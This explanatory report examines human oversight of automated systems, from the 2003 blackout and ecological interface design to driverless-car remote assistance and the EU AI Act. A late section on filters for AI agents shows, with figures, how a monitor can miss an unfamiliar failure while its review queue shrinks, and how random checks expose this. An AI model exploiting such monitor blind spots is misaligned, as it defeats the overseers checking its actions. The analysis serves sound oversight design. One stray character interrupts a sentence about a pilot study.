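On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The cascade began in northern Ohio, on the network of a utility called FirstEnergy, whose control room had by then been without working alarms for nearly two hours. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

- Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it.
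- At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned to report that a high-voltage line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.
- At 14:41, the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup. The stalled program moved too, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
- Between 15:05 and 15:41, the line reported at 14:32 and two other high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees.
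- At 15:08, computer staff restarted the main server. Their checks showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen.
- At 15:42, an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working.
- At about 16:06, the cascade began.

The failing servers had automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The system kept collecting accurate grid measurements all afternoon, so an operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand, though a screen that normally refreshed within 3 seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. But operators see no alarms when the alarm system fails, just as they see none when the grid is running normally, so they trusted their screens over the people who phoned.

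NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the electricity industry's own investigation, holds the operators partly responsible because they took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm processor. They had clues, including wall charts whose pens were drawing flat lines. But people who already miss rare signals are unlikely to be better at noticing that signals have stopped.

FirstEnergy's alarm system had no function for reporting its own failure, though engineers can set one up. A stalled program cannot report that it has stalled, so this takes a separate device, which could sound when a regular signal from the program stops. The device should also test whether alarms reach the operator's screen. A dummy alarm that had to appear there every few minutes would have exposed the fault after the restart at 15:08, when checking that the program was running would not have been enough.

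The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. Its control room received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but the staff missed them. Each alarm identified only a breaker, and the staff had to look up which line the breaker belonged to.

### Drawing the laws a plant obeys

Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators faced situations that designers had not anticipated. An alarm compares one reading with one limit, while ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and the engineering psychologist Kim Vicente developed in the 1980s, lets the operator compare readings with each other.

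Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, divide events into those that operators meet often, rare ones that designers have planned for, and ones that nobody anticipated. Designers usually choose what to display by selecting a set of faults and working out what an operator needs to diagnose each one, but this method cannot cover events that nobody anticipated.

Designers can list the relationships that hold while the plant is working properly, which Vicente and Rasmussen call constraints. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see them all can detect a fault that nobody has described. Since no one knows beforehand which constraint will break, the display has to show every variable in every constraint that matters to the plant's purpose.

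Rasmussen arranged the constraints in five levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical tank that holds 1,000 litres of water at 40°C. Each minute, ten litres flow in at 10°C and ten flow out.

| Level | In the tank | What a leak does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply 10 litres a minute at 40°C | Nothing, until the water runs short |
| Physical laws | Water in minus water out equals the change in stored water; the same holds for heat | Stored water falls although the two flows are equal |
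| Functions | Supply, store, heat and remove water | Storage fails |
| Components | Pump, valves, heater and their settings | Every setting is correct |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | A wet floor, if anyone is there to see it |

Reading up the table shows why a part is there, and reading down shows how the plant achieves its purpose. A conventional control screen shows a diagram of pipes and valves with a number beside each. It covers the top and bottom of the table but leaves out the physical laws.

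### A leak that is on nobody's list

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, show how to draw the law for water:

change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

The drawing resembles a funnel. The width of its top edge shows the inflow, and the width of its bottom edge shows the outflow. If the bottom edge is wider, the side slopes outward toward the bottom and the level should be falling. If the edges are equal, the side is vertical and the level should stay constant. A bar next to the funnel shows the actual level.

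Now suppose the tank springs a leak of 2 litres a minute. The meters still read 10 in and 10 out, so the side of the funnel is vertical, but the level is falling. After ten minutes the tank has lost 20 litres, or 2% of its contents, and an attentive operator can see that the falling level does not match the vertical funnel. A low-level alarm set at 500 litres would take more than four hours to sound. The temperature does not reveal the leak, because the escaping water carries away only its own share of the heat and the rest stays at 40°C.

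The operator still has to find out what broke the balance. The level would fall just as fast if the inflow meter read 10 when only 8 litres a minute were coming in. But then the heater would have less cold water to warm, and the temperature would start rising at 3.6°C an hour. A steady temperature therefore rules out the inflow meter, but not an outflow meter that reads too low, so somebody has to go and look. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the operator also cannot distinguish a leak of less than 0.4 litres a minute from meter error.

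An operator could do the same subtraction from three dials, but drawing it helps because people see relationships faster than they calculate them, and with fewer gross errors. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who used arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but the spread of their answers was more than ten times as wide.

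### The DURESS experiments

To test the idea, Vicente built a simulated plant called DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). It has two water supplies, each of which can feed either of two heated tanks, one to be kept at 40°C and the other at 20°C. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and every action takes effect after a delay.

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, compared an ecological display with one that showed only the physical components. Novices and experts in the physics of heat and flow watched the plant run normally, with a fault, or at random, then diagnosed the event and recalled the plant's state. Vicente concluded that the ecological display can help more with unfamiliar problems because it fits the way an expert already thinks about the plant. The display should therefore help trained operators,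 but it does not replace knowledge of the physics.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a longer experiment, in which people ran a later version of DURESS for six months with either an ecological display or a conventional diagram. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The ecological display helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and recover from them faster. Individuals differed substantially, so the choice of operator may matter as well as the display. In two other DURESS experiments, people with the ecological display also reached their targets faster and kept the plant steadier while they were learning. Both experiments balanced the groups by cognitive style.

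Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, moved the test from a simple simulation of two tanks to a full simulator of a 1,200 MW nuclear plant, with six licensed crews from an identical real plant. Each turbine operator used three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics and trends, and an ecological one. Written procedures could resolve only three of the six scenarios. An expert scored each operator's actions against a solution prepared beforehand, with separate scores for before and after the first alarm.

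The ecological display helped only with monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered, where its advantage was marked. So it helped operators notice an unforeseen problem, but Lau and colleagues found no sign that it helped them deal with it. With six operators, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The expert scored the operators live and presumably knew which display they were using, which may have influenced the scores. Even so, the result fits the theory's prediction that the display helps operators detect unlisted faults early, which is the help FirstEnergy's operators needed in 2003.

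### Where the known laws run out

An ecological display can show only the relationships its designer included. In Spain in 2025, a display that balanced only active power, the kind that does useful work, would not have shown why the voltage was rising. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that a fault may make an omitted property important, but reply that conservation of mass and energy holds in every state of a plant, so the operator always has something reliable to reason from.

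Vehicles need a different kind of display, one that shows the limits on their movement. As van Paassen, Borst and colleagues point out in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018), a crew with a mechanical failure usually reconfigures the aircraft, watches its resources and finds somewhere to land, and leaves the full diagnosis to mechanics. One experimental display shows the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain alongside the terrain ahead, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft can clear a mountain. Operators also have to plan over seconds, minutes and hours at once, and van Paassen and colleagues knew of no single display that combined all three timescales.

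Displays for learned software are harder still to design, because no equation specifies what a neural network must output for an image of a row of cones, so the operator has no balance to check. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that AI agents now plan their actions with tools and in environments that nobody fully modelled in advance. Human traffic poses the same problem, because no law of nature keeps a driver in lane or a child on the pavement. A display can still show some constraints, such as braking distances and remaining battery charge, but these will not reveal that a car has mistaken a parade for a queue.

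### Balances for a fleet

A fleet obeys several conservation laws, although one car's perception obeys none. For example, every request that arrives must either be answered or join the queue. A funnel display could show the rate of requests at its top edge and the rate of answers at its bottom edge. In the illustrative blackout with 1,000 cars and 70 agents, the top edge would represent 200 requests a minute and the bottom edge 140 answers, so a manager would see at once that the queue was growing by 60 a minute. Waymo's alert for questions about dark traffic signals covers one known cause, whereas the funnel would look the same whether the cause was a flood, a parade or a software fault that nobody had imagined.

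The number of cars is also conserved. Every car that has entered an area and not left it must be moving, parked on purpose, waiting for an answer from an agent, or stopped for no recorded reason. Suppose 60 cars are in a park, and 25 are moving, 10 are parked to pick up passengers and 5 are waiting for an agent. The other 20 are stopped for no recorded reason and correspond to the leak. Some will be at red lights, so a manager would compare the number with the usual one for that place and hour. This display would help with cars that fail to detect their own trouble, because it relies on their positions, not their requests for help.

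The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that FirstEnergy's operators had no live map board or projection of the whole network, which might have shown them the lost lines even without an alarm. But an overview can also distract, as the scheduling suggestions did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. A fleet display is therefore better given to someone who doesn't have to answer requests.

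### Showing what the machine intends and how sure it is

For the individual car, a designer can display the software's planned path, the objects it has recognised and its confidence in each. Gaube and colleagues suggest that transparency, explanations and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight. Experiments support this more clearly for information about uncertainty than for explanations.

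In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions with a computer aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence level from moment to moment. The沙second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a wrong first response. Helldin and colleagues (2013) studied 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers who could see the car's uncertainty trusted it less, and they took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

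Showing the reasons for a system's advice can also help. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people choose between plans that a software agent proposed for several uncrewed vehicles. When the display included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, people chose better and trusted the agent more, without a measurable rise in workload. But Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, found no reliable sign that explanations or confidence figures improved their joint performance.

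A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning the software is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Engineers check this on data they already have, but neural networks can be highly confident about images unlike anything in their training, so the figure is least reliable in situations nobody foresaw. Extra information also takes time to read. In the example with 70 agents, spending five more seconds on each 30-second request would reduce the number of answers from 140 to 120 a minute.

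Researchers have recently tried to save remote operators time by simplifying how they respond. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, Not Driving*, designed and evaluated an interface in which the operator gives a stuck vehicle high-level commands instead of steering it. Choosing a command takes less effort than driving over a video link, but an unforeseen situation may require a command the interface does not offer.

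### A clear question and a wrong answer

The school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows that an operator can give a wrong answer even when a machine has identified what it needs to know. The situation was ordinary. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was coming towards the bus on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three others drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed the bus before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

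The preliminary report establishes that exchange and the state of the bus. It leaves out most of what a designer would want to know:

- what pictures the agent saw, and whether the flashing lights were visible in them
- how long the agent looked before answering
- whether the workstation offered any answer besides yes and no
- whether the car had received the software update from the December recall

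Some press reports claimed more than the NTSB had. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing vehicles had prompted the car's question, but the NTSB describes these events without saying that one prompted the other. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) states a finding that the NTSB has not made. In September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and it had not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

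Whatever the cause turns out to be, the question was poor. It combined two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see them. Two separate questions would have removed that ambiguity. The workstation could also have displayed a warning that the car would drive past the bus if the agent answered "No".

Showing the software's uncertainty might have helped as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software put the chance of active signals at 70%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

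0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 11%

which is far too high beside a bus that may be loading children. An agent who saw the 70% before answering might simply agree with the software, so it would be safer to reveal the disagreement afterwards and ask for another look. If a second agent independently answered "No", the chance would drop to 0.6%. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture can easily make the same mistake, and then the second answer adds much less. A "can't tell" button that kept the car where it was would avoid forcing either of them to guess, at the cost of a short wait until the bus moved off.

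## Dividing decisions between operators and machines

However good the displays are, designers still have to settle which decisions the operator makes and what the machine does if the operator doesn't respond.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale for dividing decisions has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remote control for undersea vehicles. The table gives the levels in the wording that later researchers settled on, and applies them to the problem Spanish grid operators faced in April 2025, connecting a shunt reactor while the voltage was rising. The ten-second limit is only an example.

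| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator finds and connects a reactor |
| 2 | Lists every available reactor |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Connects it if the operator approves |
| 6 | Connects it after ten seconds unless the operator vetoes this |
| 7 | Connects it, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Connects it, and informs the operator only on request |
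| 9 | Connects it, and informs the operator only if the software judges this necessary |
| 10 | Connects it and ignores the operator |

If the operator does nothing, the reactor stays disconnected at levels 1 to 5 and goes into service at levels 6 to 10. In Spain, the final cascade probably left too little time for a person to give approval.

A single level of automation doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. On the Spanish grid, for example, instruments gathered voltage readings automatically, while people chose the reactors and switched them.

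The degree of automation rises when the machine does more of one function or takes on a later one. Researchers cannot rank every pair of systems this way, such as one that fully automates diagnosis but leaves action manual and one that partly automates both.

### What a higher degree of automation costs

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argue that the more a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014, covering 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by results. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical).

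| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations measure how consistently the results changed, not by how much, so a designer can't use them to calculate how many seconds slower a recovery would be. The workload result also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

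The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The correlation in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people follow a situation better when they choose the actions themselves. If so, operators who may have to take over should still choose some of the actions.

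But no more than three of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule. One of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, is a partial exception, since awareness was higher when the machine chose. Performance in that experiment also suffered when person and machine drew up the options together, so sharing a function isn't automatically better than giving it to one of them.

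Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness.

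Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the procedure system did not, so the experiment never tested what happens when the automation itself fails. They also point out that the operators' own ratings suggested they were more out of the loop with more automation. The first objection is convincing, but the experiment is still relevant to control rooms because it suggests that automation that keeps working need not make operators worse at handling plant faults. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence on complex real work is unsettled.

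### Approval, veto and the default

An approval scheme (level 5) and a veto scheme (level 6) can use the same software, display and operator. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine takes no action under the approval scheme but goes ahead under the veto scheme. This difference matters most when the operator is overloaded.

Suppose 1 in 20 of the machine's proposals is wrong and the operator has no time to review any of them. A system that needs approval for each action misses 19 good actions for every bad one it avoids, while a system that acts unless vetoed takes all 20. A veto is therefore better if one wrong action does less harm than missing 19 good ones, which is often true of actions that operators can reverse, such as connecting a shunt reactor.

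On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery in an automatic firing mode shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The crew brought the launchers to readiness, and the system fired without a separate order to launch.

Approval protects people only if the operator can see what is wrong with a proposal. In a 2001 experiment by Olson and Sarter, 30 airline pilots had to accept or reject electronic instructions from air traffic control, some of which conflicted with the pilots' goals or would have made the automation do something unintended. The pilots were poor at noticing these conflicts before accepting the instructions. Richard and colleagues warn that operators can end up approving AI agents' actions without really checking them. Agents that delegate tasks to one another also work faster, which leaves the operator less time to intervene before a failure has consequences.

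A designer can also make the system move to a safe state when an operator doesn't respond. If one of Aurora's driverless lorries requests help and nobody responds, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, according to Interiano. The designer then doesn't have to choose between letting the system act unchecked and having it do nothing, but this works only where the system can reach a safe state.

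### Ordering a result instead of each action

A commander in charge of a hundred aircraft cannot practically approve every action, so designers let the commander order a result instead. The commander selects a "play" (a term borrowed from team sports), such as searching a valley, and sets its limits, which might include the search boundaries, the number of aircraft and a deadline. Software assigns the aircraft and plans their routes, and the commander can change or cancel the play while it runs.

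The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of delegation in two programmes. In CODE, which held its final flights in Arizona in 2019, groups of real and simulated aircraft divided a commander's objectives among themselves. When the testers disrupted communications, the aircraft kept pursuing the objectives they already had.

The second programme, OFFSET, aimed to use swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots in cities. It held its last field trial in 2021. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues reported that one commander could supervise more than 100 vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often rose above the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions still succeeded. The trials involved too few commanders to show what an average commander could manage.

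Delegation reduces the time a commander spends on routine orders, but the number of exceptions still limits how many aircraft one person can supervise. If a commander has 100 aircraft in ten groups and spends one minute giving each group a new play every 20 minutes, the plays take 30 minutes of each hour. If 10 aircraft an hour also need a minute of individual attention, the total rises to 40 minutes, which is manageable. If all 100 need it, the total rises to 130 minutes, which is impossible.

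In Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU system, learned software proposes actions, and a rules engine can veto any that break a hard limit. Before an aircraft acts, a separately validated method, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, also has to confirm the action.

These checks enforce written limits, so they can't correct a goal that has become wrong. If friendly troops enter an area after the commander has ordered an attack there, an aircraft that has lost its radio link may still carry out the order. An order that expires after a set time, or requires fresh confirmation before any weapon is used, reduces this risk. But CODE was meant to let aircraft work without communications, and such an order gives up some of that ability.

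### Shifting work as demand changes

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between operator and machine while the system is running. Software estimates how busy the operator is from signals such as queue length, recent errors or heart rate. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software takes over a task, then returns it once the operator has time.

The 1996 monitoring experiment supports briefly returning operators to manual control, but performance also depends on which function the machine takes over. In air traffic control simulations, people performed better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it did the analysis.

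Either the operator or the computer also has to decide when work shifts between them. If the computer only suggests a shift, the operator has to make an extra decision when already busy. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an experiment in which 40 novices controlled simulated air traffic while the computer either suggested shifts or imposed them. The researchers expected the extra decision to harm analysis and decision-making most. Imposed shifts avoid that decision, but they change the machine's mode without a command, which is how pilots lose track of what their autopilots are doing.

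Adaptive automation can also become unstable. Suppose the software takes over a task when the operator is busy 80% of the time and returns it when the workload falls below that level. Taking over the task lowers the workload, so the software returns it and the workload rises again. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, as they do for alarms with a deadband. The software might take over at 80% and return the task only below 50%. The operator may not have followed the task for some time, so the software also needs to show what has changed when it returns the task.

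### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a request to a human agent and can reject the agent's advice. Waymo's cars send some requests even when the software could proceed with confidence, and the software resolves most requests before an agent answers. Sending requests early saves time when a car does need help, but it also adds to the agents' workload, as the confirmation requests did in the San Francisco blackout.

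Tesla's arrangement differs mainly in its last resort.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answering a question or proposing a path | Giving advice, changing the path or destination, or ordering a short move at low speed |
| Last resort | Prompting a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles | Driving the car at up to 10 mph |
| Limits on the last resort | Only a specially trained team may use it | The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and its software must grant access |
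| Published network delay, one way | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from abroad | None |

Delay affects remote driving much more than remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres a second. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach the agent and the command takes 250 to return, the car moves 2.2 metres before it can respond to something in the road. If the agent also needs a second to react, it moves 6.7 metres. At 30 mph, with the same delays and reaction time, it would move 20 metres. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed cap is therefore essential to its design. Tesla says its system also checks connection quality before accepting commands.

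An agent who gives advice usually takes seconds to answer, so another tenth of a second of network delay makes little difference. It matters more whether the answer is still right when it arrives. In an example Waymo has shown, an agent suggested a path and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check the path against its own sensor data, but it has much less to check against when the agent supplies a fact, as the school bus error showed.

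Markey's office found that delays varied widely between companies. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds in normal use and 500 at worst, while Motional reported 300 from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. No research or federal standard has set a safe limit on these delays for remote assistance. A limit on the total time from request to answer would probably be more useful than one on network delay alone, because the long waits in San Francisco came from the queue.

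An advantage of remote driving is that it can move a working car whose software can't find an acceptable path. Tesla says this can avoid a wait for emergency crews or field staff. With remote assistance alone, a car whose software keeps rejecting advice stays where it is until someone arrives. But remote driving needs a good connection and a practised driver, and neither is certain in a rare emergency.

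### Leaving less for operators to improvise

Designers can also reduce the number of situations in which an operator has to invent a response. They can begin by restricting where and when the system runs. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which might exclude snow, motorways or unmapped roads. Fixing three of the ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings in the earlier count reduces the number of combinations from 1,024 to 128.

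The restrictions help only if the machine or its owner detects when conditions fall outside them. A car can't drive into an excluded district if its map ends at the boundary, but fog or a power cut can start mid-journey. The system then needs a way to leave conditions it was not meant to operate in.

Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that predicts the flight path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot has not acted. The pilot can override it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, including some who had lost consciousness and could not have answered a request for approval.

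GURU uses a related pattern called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the system nears the edge of its safe range. The pattern works well when engineers can measure the distance to the limit, as they can with the height of a mountain, but it is harder to apply when the danger depends on what a pedestrian will do next.

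For slower problems, a minimal risk condition gives the operator time. A car parked safely at the roadside can wait ten minutes while the operator works out a situation that no drill covered. Motional's cars are meant to reach such a state by themselves if they lose their connection during a request for help. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always do so without guidance. The objection is strongest when the problem that made the car ask for help also prevents it from finding a safe place to stop.

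### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a driverless car can be unsafe, for example on a level crossing, in rising floodwater or across the entrance to a fire station. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

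Waymo also designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it, according to the company's letter to Markey. This makes sense if the agent is slow to answer, and after most collisions a car is safer at the roadside than in a traffic lane. But the rule depends on the software classifying the collision correctly. A safer rule would keep the car still unless its sensors could rule out a person underneath or alongside it.

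For aircraft, the alternatives to stopping have their own risks. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link may circle, return to base or land where it is. Returning is sensible for one aircraft, but if jamming cuts off a hundred at once, they may all head for the same landing area with little fuel to spare. Designers therefore need several fallback states and a rule for choosing between them that accounts for the place, the time available and what the rest of the fleet is doing.

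### Deciding which events reach a person

In most of these designs, software already decides when to call the operator. As the number of machines grows, engineers want this software to manage the operator's attention more generally by grouping related events, ranking them and discarding those that need no response. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a proposal for air traffic management, describes four steps. The system identifies a need for help, works out whether, when and how to inform the operator, gives the operator time to perceive and respond, and then carries out the solution. Its designers would adjust the timing to the situation but keep the amount of information constant, so that operators know what to expect. They hope this will reduce both sudden handovers and the need to watch for them.

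Foster proposes a similar change for AI agents, in which oversight would mean allocating human attention instead of issuing commands. This seems unavoidable if one person is responsible for thousands of actions a day. Richard and colleagues caution that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. They leave it to experiments with human subjects to determine how well people can supervise such agents.

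The main objection to filters is that they can't escalate problems they don't detect. Many rely on the software's own confidence, which is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a second model often misses the same problems as the first.

A filter that selects cases for an operator to review can make an unfamiliar failure look like an improvement. Suppose a group of AI agents takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 4% of the others. The operator receives 90 + 396 = 486 cases, or about eight hours' work at a minute each. If the agents then begin to fail in an unfamiliar way and the filter catches only 20 of the 100 harmful actions, the operator receives 20 + 396 = 416 cases. The queue is 14% shorter, but the number of harmful actions that nobody sees has risen from 10 to 80.

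Random checks can expose this. If someone also reviews a random 100 of the unflagged actions each day, the chance of finding at least one of the 80 harmful ones is 57% on the first day and 99.7% within a week, provided the reviewer recognises the harm. This takes less than two extra hours a day. Random checks are good for discovering a recurring failure, but they will usually miss a single disastrous action and may find it only after the damage is done. An action that could do irreversible harm therefore needs a check before it takes effect, whatever the software's confidence score.

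## What rules and organisations must provide for control to be real

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 controlled their missile in a narrow sense, because they decided to launch it. But whether anyone in their position could reasonably have decided better depends largely on choices other people had made months or years before.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

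The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

In 2018 two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave it a more exact meaning. They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. A driver who brakes for a child is responding to a reason, but one whose foot hits the pedal during a seizure is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied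 this to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve the system's actions. When an F-16 automatically pulls up over a mountain while its pilot is unconscious, it satisfies the tracking condition because it does what the pilot would have wanted. The Patriot battery failed that condition even though people fired the missile, because it destroyed an aircraft they had strong reason to protect.

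When a system enters a state that nobody foresaw, tracking depends on whether someone who sees what matters can change what the machines do. During the San Francisco blackout, firefighters and dispatchers knew which cars were in the way but were stuck on hold. Each car was doing what its designers intended, but the fleet could not respond to the most important reason that evening, the need to let an ambulance through.

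Tracing is harder to satisfy, because by definition nobody understood the exact state beforehand. An agent who confirmed that one junction was clear could not have known how the backlog was affecting the rest of the city. But managers could have foreseen a surge of requests, so responsibility for the delays falls mainly on whoever decided how many agents to employ and where a car could wait for an answer. Responsibility for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes falls heavily on those who left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

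A company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a senior manager as the responsible person. Different engineers may understand the perception software, the staffing model and the radio network, while nobody understands how the three might fail together. The tracking condition also doesn't settle whose reasons come first when, for example, a passenger wants to get home and a fire chief wants the street empty, so the company has to rank such reasons before the emergency.

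### What five sets of rules require

Rules on human oversight differ in what they require a company to provide. Some require a person or a capability, which an inspector can check on an ordinary day. Others set a staffing level or a result the company must demonstrate.

| Rule | Main requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person with certain capabilities | How well the oversight must work |
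| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Room for human judgment, and a demonstrated result for the weapon | How much judgment is enough |
| California's rules for driverless cars | A person, a communication link and response times | How many agents a fleet needs |
| Germany's law on autonomous driving | A qualified person with certain capabilities | How many vehicles one person may supervise |
| China's guidelines for autonomous taxis | A staffing level | Whether that staff could cope with an emergency |

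### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

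Some of Article 14's requirements fit poorly with the research on operators. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, yet a reminder did not protect the pilots in the false engine-fire study. Requiring that a system can halt in a safe state makes sense for a car but means little for an airliner in flight. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" allows for such differences, but it also makes the duty less definite.

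Article 14 sets a staffing number only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The second person helps only if they actually check the match. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of oversight in hiring and found that appointing two overseers created a risk that neither would take full responsibility.

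None of these requirements applies yet. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct under the original act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

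Systems already on the market on those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a control system in early 2027 might therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 14. This will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a neural network as a significant change.

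Companies also lack a technical standard for effective oversight. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

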